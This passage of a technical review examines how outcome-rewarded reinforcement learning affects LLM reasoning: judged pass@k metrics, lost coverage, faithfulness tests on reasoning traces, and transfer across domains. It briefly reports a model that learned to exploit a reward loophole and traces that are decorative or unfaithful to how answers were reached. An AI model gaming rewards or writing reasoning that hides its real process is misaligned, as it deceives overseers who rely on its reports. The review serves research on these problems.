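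The middle-number result also needs some care, because the program picked the number at random from a long solution, typically 12,000 to 24,000 tokens outside the school exams. The number may have come from a side calculation or an attempt that the model later dropped, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps depended on it. In the lottery example, the total of 115 still comes from the correct 24, so a lenient reader could treat the 25 as a typing error. The test shows that the judges overlook isolated slips, which is less serious than accepting an argument like the one about the rhombus.

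Other evidence also suggests that judges miss serious errors. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a 2026 study that gave strong models a set of solutions with right answers but invalid reasoning, and the models rated up to half of them as flawless. Ren and colleagues built a detector with stronger judges and more specific instructions, but it also missed many of the shortcuts that experts had marked.

### The gap between the two scores

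Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judge changes the score. They subtracted CoT-Pass@64 from pass@64 on the four competition benchmarks, with Qwen3.6 as judge. The gap averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models from 2026.

| | Qwen2.5 models | Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap at $k=64$ (points) | 19.7 | 4.1 |
| 95% confidence interval | 16.4 to 23.0 | 2.7 to 5.5 |
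| Right answers that the judge approved (%) | 61.6 | 94.8 |

They take this to mean that CoT-Pass@k adds almost nothing to pass@k for current models. The two scores are close, but that doesn't prove the judge is bad, because even a perfect judge would reject fewer solutions from current models if they reason better.

The approval rates show that the judge responds to something in the traces besides the final answer. Every solution in that row has a right answer, so a judge that checked only the answers would have approved both groups equally often. This one rejected 38% of the older models' solutions and 5% of the newer models'. It may have been rejecting reasoning that didn't lead to the stated answer, such as the Miracle Steps that Mang and colleagues describe. If so, the rejections would partly support the claim that Qwen2.5-32B often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. But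 the audit can't confirm that the rejections were justified, and it didn't include DAPO-Qwen-32B, so it doesn't retest the trained model's lead.

Part of the narrowing comes from the formula, which counts a problem as kept if the judge approves even one right answer. Newer models usually solved a problem in dozens of their 64 attempts. In 287 cases, a newer model had at least 33 right answers to a problem, and the judge rejected every one of those answers in only one case. Older models usually had eight or fewer right answers, and the judge rejected them all in 80 of those 116 cases. But when models in either group had only one or two right answers to a problem, the newer ones still kept 68% of the problems and the older ones 24%, so the number of right answers doesn't fully explain the difference.

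Token limits also affect the scores. On AIME 2026 in English, raising the limit for the Qwen3.5 models from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens increased pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%, because most attempts had hit the lower limit before finishing. The gap between the two metrics was zero at both limits. When Gemma 4 judged newer models with thinking mode on, the measured gap was 5.7 points, but up to 93% of it came from judgments that hit the judge's own token limit before reaching a verdict.

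The audit has other limits. The damaged solutions came from a single model family, the solvers from 2026 had at most 9 billion parameters, and none of the judges was a leading commercial model. All the problems were mathematical. The comparison of old and new models is also observational, so it can't show why the gap narrowed.

Taşaltı and colleagues propose two checks for any metric of this kind. Its developers should publish how often the judge approves solutions with correct answers but deliberately damaged reasoning. They should also report the judged score next to plain pass@k, at more than one token limit and with thinking mode both on and off. Both checks need few resources compared with the judging itself. For the first, it would be better to damage a step that the answer depends on, so that nobody can dismiss the error as a slip.

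### Why training can lose solutions

Neither metric explains why a trained model would stop solving problems that its starting model could solve. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this to the small number of attempts per problem during training. If a model solves a problem with probability $w$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance that none is right is

$$(1-w)^G$$

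With $w=0.01$ and eight attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 92%. When that happens, the problem gives GRPO no training signal. Updates from easier problems still change the same parameters and make the model's usual approaches more dominant, so a rare right solution can become even rarer before training reinforces it.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The table gives the averages.

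| Omni-MATH test problems solved (%) | $k=1$ | $k=16$ | $k=64$ | $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| After GRPO | 25.1 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| After GRPO with protection for rarely solved problems | 29.0 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

The starting model overtook the GRPO model only after more than 64 attempts, and its lead was less than a point. On MATH-500, the starting model never overtook the GRPO model.

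In a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou looked at those that the starting model solved in under 10% of its attempts but had a reasonable chance of solving in 256. On these, pass@256 fell by 39 points after GRPO. This fits the explanation but is hard to reconcile with the table. The starting model's score rose by 30 points between 16 and 256 attempts, so rarely solved problems must be common in the Omni-MATH test set, and a 39-point loss on them should have lowered the total by much more than 0.8 points. Zhou's counts of lost problems are also inconsistent. One table gives 654 for the rarely solved problems alone and another gives 201 for all problems, so the two can't refer to the same set.

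The last row of the table is better evidence for the explanation. For problems that the starting model failed in all eight trial attempts, Zhou replaced the usual update with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The resulting model outperformed the GRPO model at every $k$ and the starting model even at 256 attempts, so outcome rewards don't necessarily reduce coverage. However, this result comes from a single-author workshop paper on one model, and the penalty is meant to preserve solutions, not create new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning on an ordered series of problems, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond its starting point.

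### Planning a solution and carrying it out

If training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, it should help more with carrying out a method than with finding one. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* by separating *planning* (choosing the right steps) from *execution* (doing them correctly). They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on MATH and sampled 64 attempts at each MATH-500 problem.

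GPT-4.1-mini first checked whether each attempt contained all the essential steps of a reference solution. If an attempt did, GPT-4.1-mini looked for mistakes that had led to a wrong answer. Even the smallest model usually produced a valid plan before training. Training improved execution at every model size and had a smaller effect on planning. It reduced elementary mathematical mistakes and simple contradictions, but not mistakes about high-school mathematics.

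The planning result is more informative than the execution result. Because the execution check was designed to find mistakes behind wrong answers, a solution with a valid plan and a right answer would normally pass, even if its steps were unsound. Better execution therefore means little more than more right answers. The grades also come from a language model, though Qin and colleagues say the grades agreed closely with human judgment in the examples they inspected.

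Their coverage test doesn't depend on that judge. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and compared the two models, each at its best temperature. Training makes a model's attempts more alike, so a temperature that gives the starting model useful variety may give the trained model too little. Even with this adjustment, GRPO didn't noticeably increase the number of test problems solved in 64 attempts, and when they compared the 1.5B model's results problem by problem, they found no newly solved ones.

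To see when coverage can grow, Qin and colleagues built a toy task in which a small model must work out a hidden sequence of actions and apply it. GRPO increased coverage only slightly at first. The increase was larger when they removed misleading cues from the data, reduced the number of possible actions or provided four times as many training problems. So the lack of new solutions on MATH-500 may reflect the training data as much as the reward. Finding out whether models can learn new combinations of skills requires tests on harder and combined problems.

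### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof can be checked without a judge's opinion. In a language such as Lean, the model writes the statement and its proof as code, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions or results already proved, regardless of how convincing the surrounding text looks.

Inserted errors would have a very different effect here. A proof that stops early fails, and so does one in which someone changes a number that a later step depends on, unless the remaining argument still proves the statement. Qwen2.5-32B could not have used its claim that the rhombus was a square without first proving it. Lucky guesses also stop being a problem, because a model that guesses 480 still has to prove that 480 is right.

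The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. Overlooking these conventions in translation can turn a false claim into a provable one. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. When the problem asks for a value, the formal statement must also require an explicit answer, or the model may be able to define the answer as "the number the problem asks for" and prove that. Someone who understands both versions has to compare them, and evaluators must reject proofs that add new axioms or use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

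A valid proof is also weak evidence of how the model found it. The model may have remembered it, or found it after thousands of failed attempts. The text it wrote before the proof may be full of mistakes, because the checker checks only the code. A proof that goes through every case by brute force is as valid as one that explains why the result holds. Tests on altered problems are therefore still needed to find out whether the model has a method that carries over. Many questions in science, or about pictures and everyday situations, also have no agreed formal version to prove.

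Formal proofs would be a good test for the coverage dispute, though. Blind guessing almost never produces a valid proof of a hard theorem, even in 1,024 attempts, so pass@k would count sound arguments without any judge. The starting model would have to know Lean well before the training under study, because otherwise the trained model could score higher just by learning to write the language.

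## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A flawless trace doesn't show how the model found its answer. The model may have reached the answer as soon as it read the question, then written a derivation that played no part in it. To test whether a model uses its trace, researchers alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Taşaltı and colleagues similarly inserted errors, but they were testing judges rather than the model that gives the answer.

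### Cutting the trace short

A *truncation test* stops a model partway through its trace and makes it answer at once. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) credits Lanham and colleagues (2023) with introducing this approach. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned it into a score called *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR). Take a trace of $T$ tokens. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the same probability after the whole trace. Then

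$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a single yes-or-no event, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T) = h\!\left(\tfrac{p_k+p_T}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(h(p_k)+h(p_T)\big)$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy in bits. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, every term is zero and so is the score. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last step and then jumps to 0.9, almost every term is $h(0.5)-h(0.1) = 1-0.47$, and the score is about 0.53 bits.

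Scores between these extremes are harder to interpret. If the jump comes halfway through and the model spends the second half checking its work, the score drops to about 0.27, although the derivation mattered just as much. If a trace raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 at the very end, the score is only 0.09. A useful trace can therefore get a low score, especially when the model already had a fair chance of guessing right.

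### Can someone else get the answer from it?

Yu and colleagues' other measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), asks whether the trace contains enough information to determine an answer. They delete the answer from the trace $t$, which leaves $t'$, and have a second model (GPT-4o-mini) follow the reasoning twice, once with the question $q$ and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[A(q,t') = A(t')\big]$$

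Here $A$ is the second model's answer, and the score is 1 if its two answers match and 0 if they don't. A high score doesn't require every step to be present or correct. A low score doesn't always mean the trace is faulty. For example, a trace might say that turning a matrix by 810 degrees is the same as turning it by 90, so one should swap rows with columns and then reverse each row. That method is complete, but nobody can get the answer from it without seeing the matrix.

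### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated puzzles and exercises with automatic checkers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy grew by more than 50 percentage points.

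Some traces clearly contained no reasoning. For Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trained model wrote, in one sentence, that the player had to find the right number for each cell. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the same tasks, ended up copying the placeholder from its instructions, so its entire trace was "reasoning process here".

The best evidence that such traces weren't needed comes from a control run in which Yu and colleagues repeated the training but instructed the models to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote a trace finished 5.3 points lower on average than the ones that didn't. On tasks where at least one score ended high, writing a trace added 18 points. This control doesn't depend on how one interprets a score of 0.09, and it supports the two measures where they agree.

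The choice of tasks may partly explain the pattern, since many are short manipulations of grids and strings. When Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The accuracy gain was 45 points, so 50 isn't a sharp threshold. Model size also matters, as most tasks ended with low scores for the 1.5B model, while sufficiency generally improved for the 7B model.

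A trace can matter to the answer and still be wrong. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3-|x|$. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. Yu and colleagues print the trained model's trace as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning, but it describes the region as a triangle with corners at $(-3,3)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$. That triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area is also 4.5. Neither measure is designed to catch such a mistake.

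### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to make the answer depend on the trace. The first was a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They picked eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and trained the model to imitate worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed. Without this step, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 worked solutions, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. With more examples, accuracy generally ended between 50% and 63%.

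So written reasoning could help on these tasks. Outcome rewards alone had led the model to a weaker method that didn't need it, probably because the model rarely wrote a useful trace that the reward could reinforce. But the examples also taught the model how to do the tasks, so the gain in accuracy didn't come only from relying more on the text.

The second remedy adds one of the scores to the reward:

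$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$$

With either weight set to 1, accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone, and raising one score generally raised the other. Yu and colleagues worried that models would raise sufficiency by repeating the question in the trace, so they also scored the traces with paraphrases of the question removed, and the improvement remained.

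These rewards still don't check whether the reasoning is valid. The causal importance reward favors traces that delay the answer, regardless of what they say before it. In one trace, a model rewarded for sufficiency had to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It counted ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two totals were equal. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in models that take images as well as text. Rewarding agreement between trace and answer helped preserve that agreement, but training could also collapse onto shortcuts.

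### What a low score leaves open

A low score shows that the model didn't need the text, but the model may still have a sound procedure, because it also computes internally before it writes each token. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can explain why without having used the explanation to find the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studied this in models trained on artificial arithmetic-like tasks. When the written steps in the training data contained enough errors, the models began carrying out two operations at once and skipping the step in between. Such a model ignores part of its text but can still apply a sound rule.

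Other researchers treat the same kind of curve as a warning sign. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reward a model would earn if it had to answer after each portion of its trace. A Qwen2.5-3B model that had learned to exploit a loophole in a mathematics task earned the reward early, while a model without the loophole needed the full trace. An early answer can come from a shortcut, a memorized solution, or real competence at an easy problem, and truncating the trace doesn't reveal which. Testing the model on variants of the problem can help. If a model trained to answer without a trace still succeeds after hard perturbations, its internal procedure is probably sound in the working sense.

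### Where the answer is written

Researchers can also corrupt some of a trace's steps, rather than cutting it short, and have the model answer from the damaged text. If corrupting a step lowers accuracy, they infer that the step was important for computing the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that such studies often find where the answer is stated rather than where the model computes it.

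Worked solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points, while corrupting the first or middle third made no difference. Garcia then removed only the answer line and repeated the test, and corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. This suggests that most of the original drop came from corrupting the answer line rather than the final reasoning steps.

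A further experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately.

| Solution shown to the model | Qwen2.5-3B correct (%) | Qwen3-8B correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, right answer line | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupted steps, right answer line | 95 | 98.7 |
| Sound steps, wrong answer line | 40 | 35.3 |
| Corrupted steps, wrong answer line | 2 | 4.7 |

The answer line mattered much more than the steps, though sound steps prevented some wrong answers. The effect fades in larger models. On one version of the test, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the wrong line 59%, 6% and 1% of the time. A stronger wording of the wrong line raised the 7B figure to 100%, so these rates depend on the prompt. When Garcia replaced the answer line with one particular sentence, the 7B model gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. The exact numbers are risky to rely on because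 they come from a single-author preprint, but the large drop after removing one line is hard to dismiss.

Copying a stated answer is also little evidence of how the model would have found it. Garcia tested this by stopping Qwen2.5-3B partway through its own solutions. Its accuracy was 1.5% before any steps, 2% after one, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions. So the model needed its written steps on these problems, even though the corruption test had made most of them look unimportant. Truncation is less affected by the answer-position problem, because the model has to produce the answer itself if it is stopped before the answer line.

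### Following a trace and needing it

Corruption tests whether a model follows a misleading trace, and truncation tests whether it needs its trace. The results can differ, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Of Chains and Gains* for models that rate the quality of photographs. They compared Qwen2.5-VL models before and after outcome-rewarded training. The table shows how closely the models' ratings matched the human ranking of the images, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

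| Model | Own trace | Trace written for another image | Meaningless filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Before training, the models did just as well with filler in place of their reasoning, so they didn't need the reasoning, even though a trace about the wrong image made their ratings much worse. Training made them much harder to mislead, especially the smaller model.

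The traces also improved. When the untrained 7B model received the trained model's traces for the same images, its score rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained model scored 0.88 with the untrained model's traces. Training had therefore produced more useful text and a model that did not depend on it. Part of the untrained model's gain may be another case of copying, since a trace that calls a picture sharp and well exposed nearly states the rating. Rating images also differs from mathematics in that most of the evidence is available to the model at once.

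### Larger reasoning models

Comparable measurements exist for much larger models, though without a test of the starting model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They made the models answer before finishing their reasoning, trained probes to predict the final answer from the models' internal activations, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

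On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that relies largely on recall, the answer was often available from the start, well before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe began at least 90% confident and stayed there. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers began near chance and improved gradually over the trace. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

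Boppana and colleagues call the text after an early decision "performative", which seems too harsh for some of it. The label would cover a model that recalls a historical term and then explains it, but a careful teacher does the same. The later text can also serve as a check on the early answer. On a question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer for Python 2, then identified the difference at step 38 and switched. Reconsiderations and similar turns were about half as frequent in traces where the probe was confident throughout, which suggests that they usually accompany real uncertainty.

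Smaller reasoning models also seem to decide early on many questions. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made Qwen3-4B answer after every sentence of its reasoning and found that the answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. But this average includes tool-choice tasks, where the answer almost never changed. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that nearly half of reasoning models' correct solutions stayed correct when only the first quarter of the trace was kept.

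Early answers can look more independent of the trace than they are. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that four reasoning models sometimes kept reasoning in the answer after the marker that ends the trace was inserted. When a test lets a model write freely after the cut, the model may therefore get credit for an answer it hadn't yet reached. Boppana and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities of the four options directly.

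It remains unclear whether outcome rewards cause early decisions in large models. *RFEval* (2026) compared released versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B that had received different kinds of further training. It found that reinforcement learning can make the reasoning less faithful, judged by how the models respond to altered reasoning. Larger models may also decide early because they have more facts stored in their parameters. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could generally read the answer earlier in larger models. A very large model might therefore score low on causal importance because the questions are easy for it, whatever its training rewarded.

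## Transfer to other domains

If outcome-rewarded training on mathematics makes a model better at reasoning in general, the model should also improve at tasks such as planning or programming. In a *transfer test*, researchers train a model on one domain and test it on others. They compare it with the starting model, and often with a copy trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. Any difference between the two trained copies must then come from how they learned.

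A transfer test rules out some kinds of proxy gain. Memorized answers to mathematics problems don't help on a medical exam, and a shortcut that passes a mathematics checker will rarely pass one that runs computer programs. But the test doesn't rule out gains from habits that can raise scores in every domain, such as marking the final answer clearly.

### Reward against imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding right answers, and the other to imitate solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B that reached the right answer.

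| Benchmark | What it tests | Before (%) | After GRPO (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HEAD-QA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
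| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The copies improved by about the same amount on AIME 2024. Outside mathematics, the GRPO copy improved on all eight benchmarks, while the imitation copy got worse on six.

Huan and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less than imitation does. When asked for a resignation email, the GRPO copy produced 14 tokens that the starting model would have ranked differently, while the imitation copy produced 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a long mathematical solution. The explanation is plausible, but imitation also used a learning rate 50 times as high, which may account for some of the larger change. Their measure of change in the models' internal activations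 also fits the explanation poorly. On the four benchmarks that need little reasoning (the last four in the table), the measured change was almost the same for the two copies, at 36.9 and 38.2, although their scores differed greatly.

Released models showed a similar contrast. All nine models trained by imitation got worse on tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement improved. But all six reinforcement-trained models started from base models, while seven of the nine imitation-trained models started from instruction-tuned ones, which had more skill at following instructions to lose. The experiment with two copies of one model avoids this problem.

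### An index that one benchmark can dominate

To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues take the average relative gain over the benchmarks $B_g$ in a group $g$ and divide it by the same average for mathematics:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{after}}-R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

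$R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. An index of 50 means the average relative gain was half as large as in mathematics, and a negative index means scores fell.

Dividing by the starting score gives great weight to benchmarks where the model started badly. The GRPO copy's relative gain is 511% on ACPBench, against 37% on LiveCodeBench. For the four benchmarks that need reasoning outside mathematics, applying the formula to the published scores gives about 84 for the GRPO copy and 86 for the imitation copy, so imitation transfers just as well on this index. Huan and colleagues report 79.6 and 68.6. Without ACPBench, the recalculated figures are about 15 and −1.

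The starting score of 10.7% on ACPBench also looks wrong. The questions are multiple choice, so blind guessing would score higher unless each question had more than nine options. The starting model probably failed to answer in the format the grader expected. CoQA has a similar effect on the index for tasks that need little reasoning, which is 29 for GRPO and −41 for imitation with CoQA included, but 5 and −37 without it.

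The index also grows when the gain in mathematics is small. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without a long reasoning trace, improved much less in mathematics than the other two and had an index of 742. The changes on individual benchmarks are more informative. GRPO produced modest gains in most domains, while imitation produced large losses in several.

### Six domains

Other studies found that gains from reinforcement learning transferred less evenly across domains. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of training problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (such as predicting a program's output) and questions about tables. For each domain, they trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems.

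Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after the model trained in other domains, but scores on logic, simulation and table questions rose mainly when it trained on the same kind of problem. Training in other domains also raised scores more on easier benchmarks such as MATH-500 than on AIME 2024.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring this knowledge out. They didn't measure how much of each domain the models had seen, but the idea fits Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards can raise a mathematics score by 21 points. A similar rise after training on code therefore doesn't show that a skill has carried over from programming.

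Learning to format answers correctly could produce the same pattern. To guard against this, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained every copy until its scores levelled off, by which time it should have learned to follow the instructions. The trained copies can therefore be compared with each other, but the starting model hasn't had this practice, so any gain over its score can include better formatting. Longer answers are less likely to explain all the gains, because training on mathematics and science lengthened the model's answers in those domains, but training on code, logic and tables shortened them.

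Even for one model and one pair of domains, transfer can depend on which training problems researchers choose. Training Qwen2.5-7B mainly on hard mathematics problems, rather than the full range, gave a higher best score on AIME 2024 (21.7% versus 15.8%) but a lower one on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks (73.1% versus 82.3%).

### Better at puzzles, worse at code?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, conclude that mathematics training helps with puzzles but harms coding. They trained the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. The puzzles were Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid of facts such as who lives in which house, and Knights and Knaves. The coding tests were HumanEval and MBPP, which both consist of short Python programming problems.

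| Accuracy (%) | Knights and Knaves | Zebra puzzles | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before | 17.9 | 0.3 | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| Base, after mathematics | 26.7 | 21.5 | 82.0 | 39.2 |
| Instruct, before | 10.1 | 31.5 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| Instruct, after mathematics | 25.0 | 29.7 | 78.1 | 53.6 |

The base model's 21-point gain on Zebra puzzles after mathematics training probably came mostly from learning the format. The Instruct version already scored 31.5% and gained nothing from the same training, and training the base model on code instead raised its score to 31.2%. The gains on Knights and Knaves are better evidence that mathematics training helped with logic, because both versions improved.

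The harm to coding is also doubtful for the base model. Its average over the two coding tests fell, but it gained 12 points on HumanEval while losing 26 on MBPP. A loss of programming skill should have lowered both. The MBPP prompt contained three worked examples and the HumanEval prompt none, so training may instead have changed how the model responds to examples. The Instruct model lost points on both tests, which fits better with the conclusion that training harmed coding.

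In another experiment, Li and colleagues show that the prompt template can greatly affect test scores. They trained the base and Instruct models on Knights and Knaves, then changed only the template. The Instruct model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the template used in training and 1.8% with Qwen's usual template, which asks for the answer in a different form. On MBPP, the base model scored 51.8% with the training template and 64.4% with Qwen's, almost the same as its 64.8% before training, so whether puzzle training harmed its coding depends on the template.

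### Generated problems and games

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of generated problems at a time and tested it on others. These problems, which Yu and colleagues also used, are unlikely to have been in a model's training data. Scores rose in 13 of the 16 reported combinations of training and test categories and fell by at most 2.3 points in the other three. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%.

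Some of these gains may again come from formatting, because the training reward included a bonus for a properly formatted answer. The gains from training on games are the most suspect. That training raised the score on a game left out of the training from 0% to only 3.3%, yet it raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. A model that learned so little about other games probably didn't learn much algebra from the games it trained on. It may instead have learned to format its answers or to write out its steps.

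Results on ordinary benchmarks suggest the same conclusion. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical categories, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, where the prompt had no worked examples. On GSM8K, where the prompt had eight, it gained half a point, well within the margin of error. Worked examples show the model how to present an answer, which leaves less for training to improve. But GSM8K is also easier, and the model already scored 76.2% on it before training, which could also explain the smaller gain.

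In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 games that show the board as a grid of text characters. The trained model scored 63.5% on Reasoning Gym problems, more than the starting model and more than copies trained on mathematics or code. Mathematics is therefore not always the best training domain for general reasoning. But Reasoning Gym includes many games and grid puzzles, so its problems are closer to the training games than the change of benchmark suggests.

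### The same mathematics, two models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to reconcile such results. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the problems from Huan and colleagues' study, and trained other copies to imitate solutions by Qwen3-32B. The table shows some of the changes in score.

| Change (points) | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, imitation | Gemma, GRPO | Gemma, imitation |
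|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +18.8 | +48.7 | +2.5 | +5.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | +5.9 | −10.6 | +0.3 | −21.6 |
| ACPBench | +11.8 | +7.5 | −4.3 | −19.7 |
| ToolUse | −8.2 | −26.8 | +9.3 | −34.0 |
| MC-TACO | +13.5 | +16.7 | −8.4 | −9.1 |
| IFEval | −6.6 | −44.2 | −1.2 | −45.4 |
| HaluEval | −6.7 | −35.8 | −1.0 | −61.2 |

Of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, GRPO raised Qwen's score on eight and Gemma's on four. Imitation raised Qwen's score on four and Gemma's on none. Reinforcement learning still did less damage than imitation, but it didn't reliably help, and training on the same problems could help one model and harm the other.

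The study also nearly repeats Huan and colleagues' experiment, but its results differ. Qwen's scores on IFEval and HaluEval rose in the earlier experiment but fell in this one, and its score on AIME 2024 reached only 33.1%, compared with 55.7% before. On ACPBench, the starting model scored 54.3% rather than 10.7%, which supports the suspicion about the earlier figure. A single training run therefore can't establish even the direction of a small transfer effect.

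Some of the losses from imitation look like format failures. Both imitation copies scored exactly 0% on HaluEval, which asks for "Yes" or "No". A model that had only lost the ability to spot invented facts would still get some of these right by guessing. For HEAD-QA and MC-TACO, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model didn't have to write anything. On these two benchmarks, imitation lowered Gemma's scores by less than 10 points and didn't lower Qwen's.

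### Choosing between strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain uneven transfer by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. On their account, training on mathematics changes which strategies a model prefers, and the new preferences carry over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. Let $S$ be the strategies that training favours most for a new problem, and $M$ the strategies that work on it. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability that the trained model picks a working strategy is

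$$P_{\text{after}}(M) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(S\cap M)}{P_{\text{before}}(S)}$$

Suppose a starting model tries listing cases 50% of the time, algebra 30% of the time and working backwards 20% of the time, and only working backwards succeeds. If training eliminates listing cases and keeps the other two strategies in the same ratio, the chance of success doubles to $0.2/0.5$, or 40%. If training eliminates working backwards instead, the chance falls to zero. In both cases, training changes how often the model uses its existing strategies without adding a new one.

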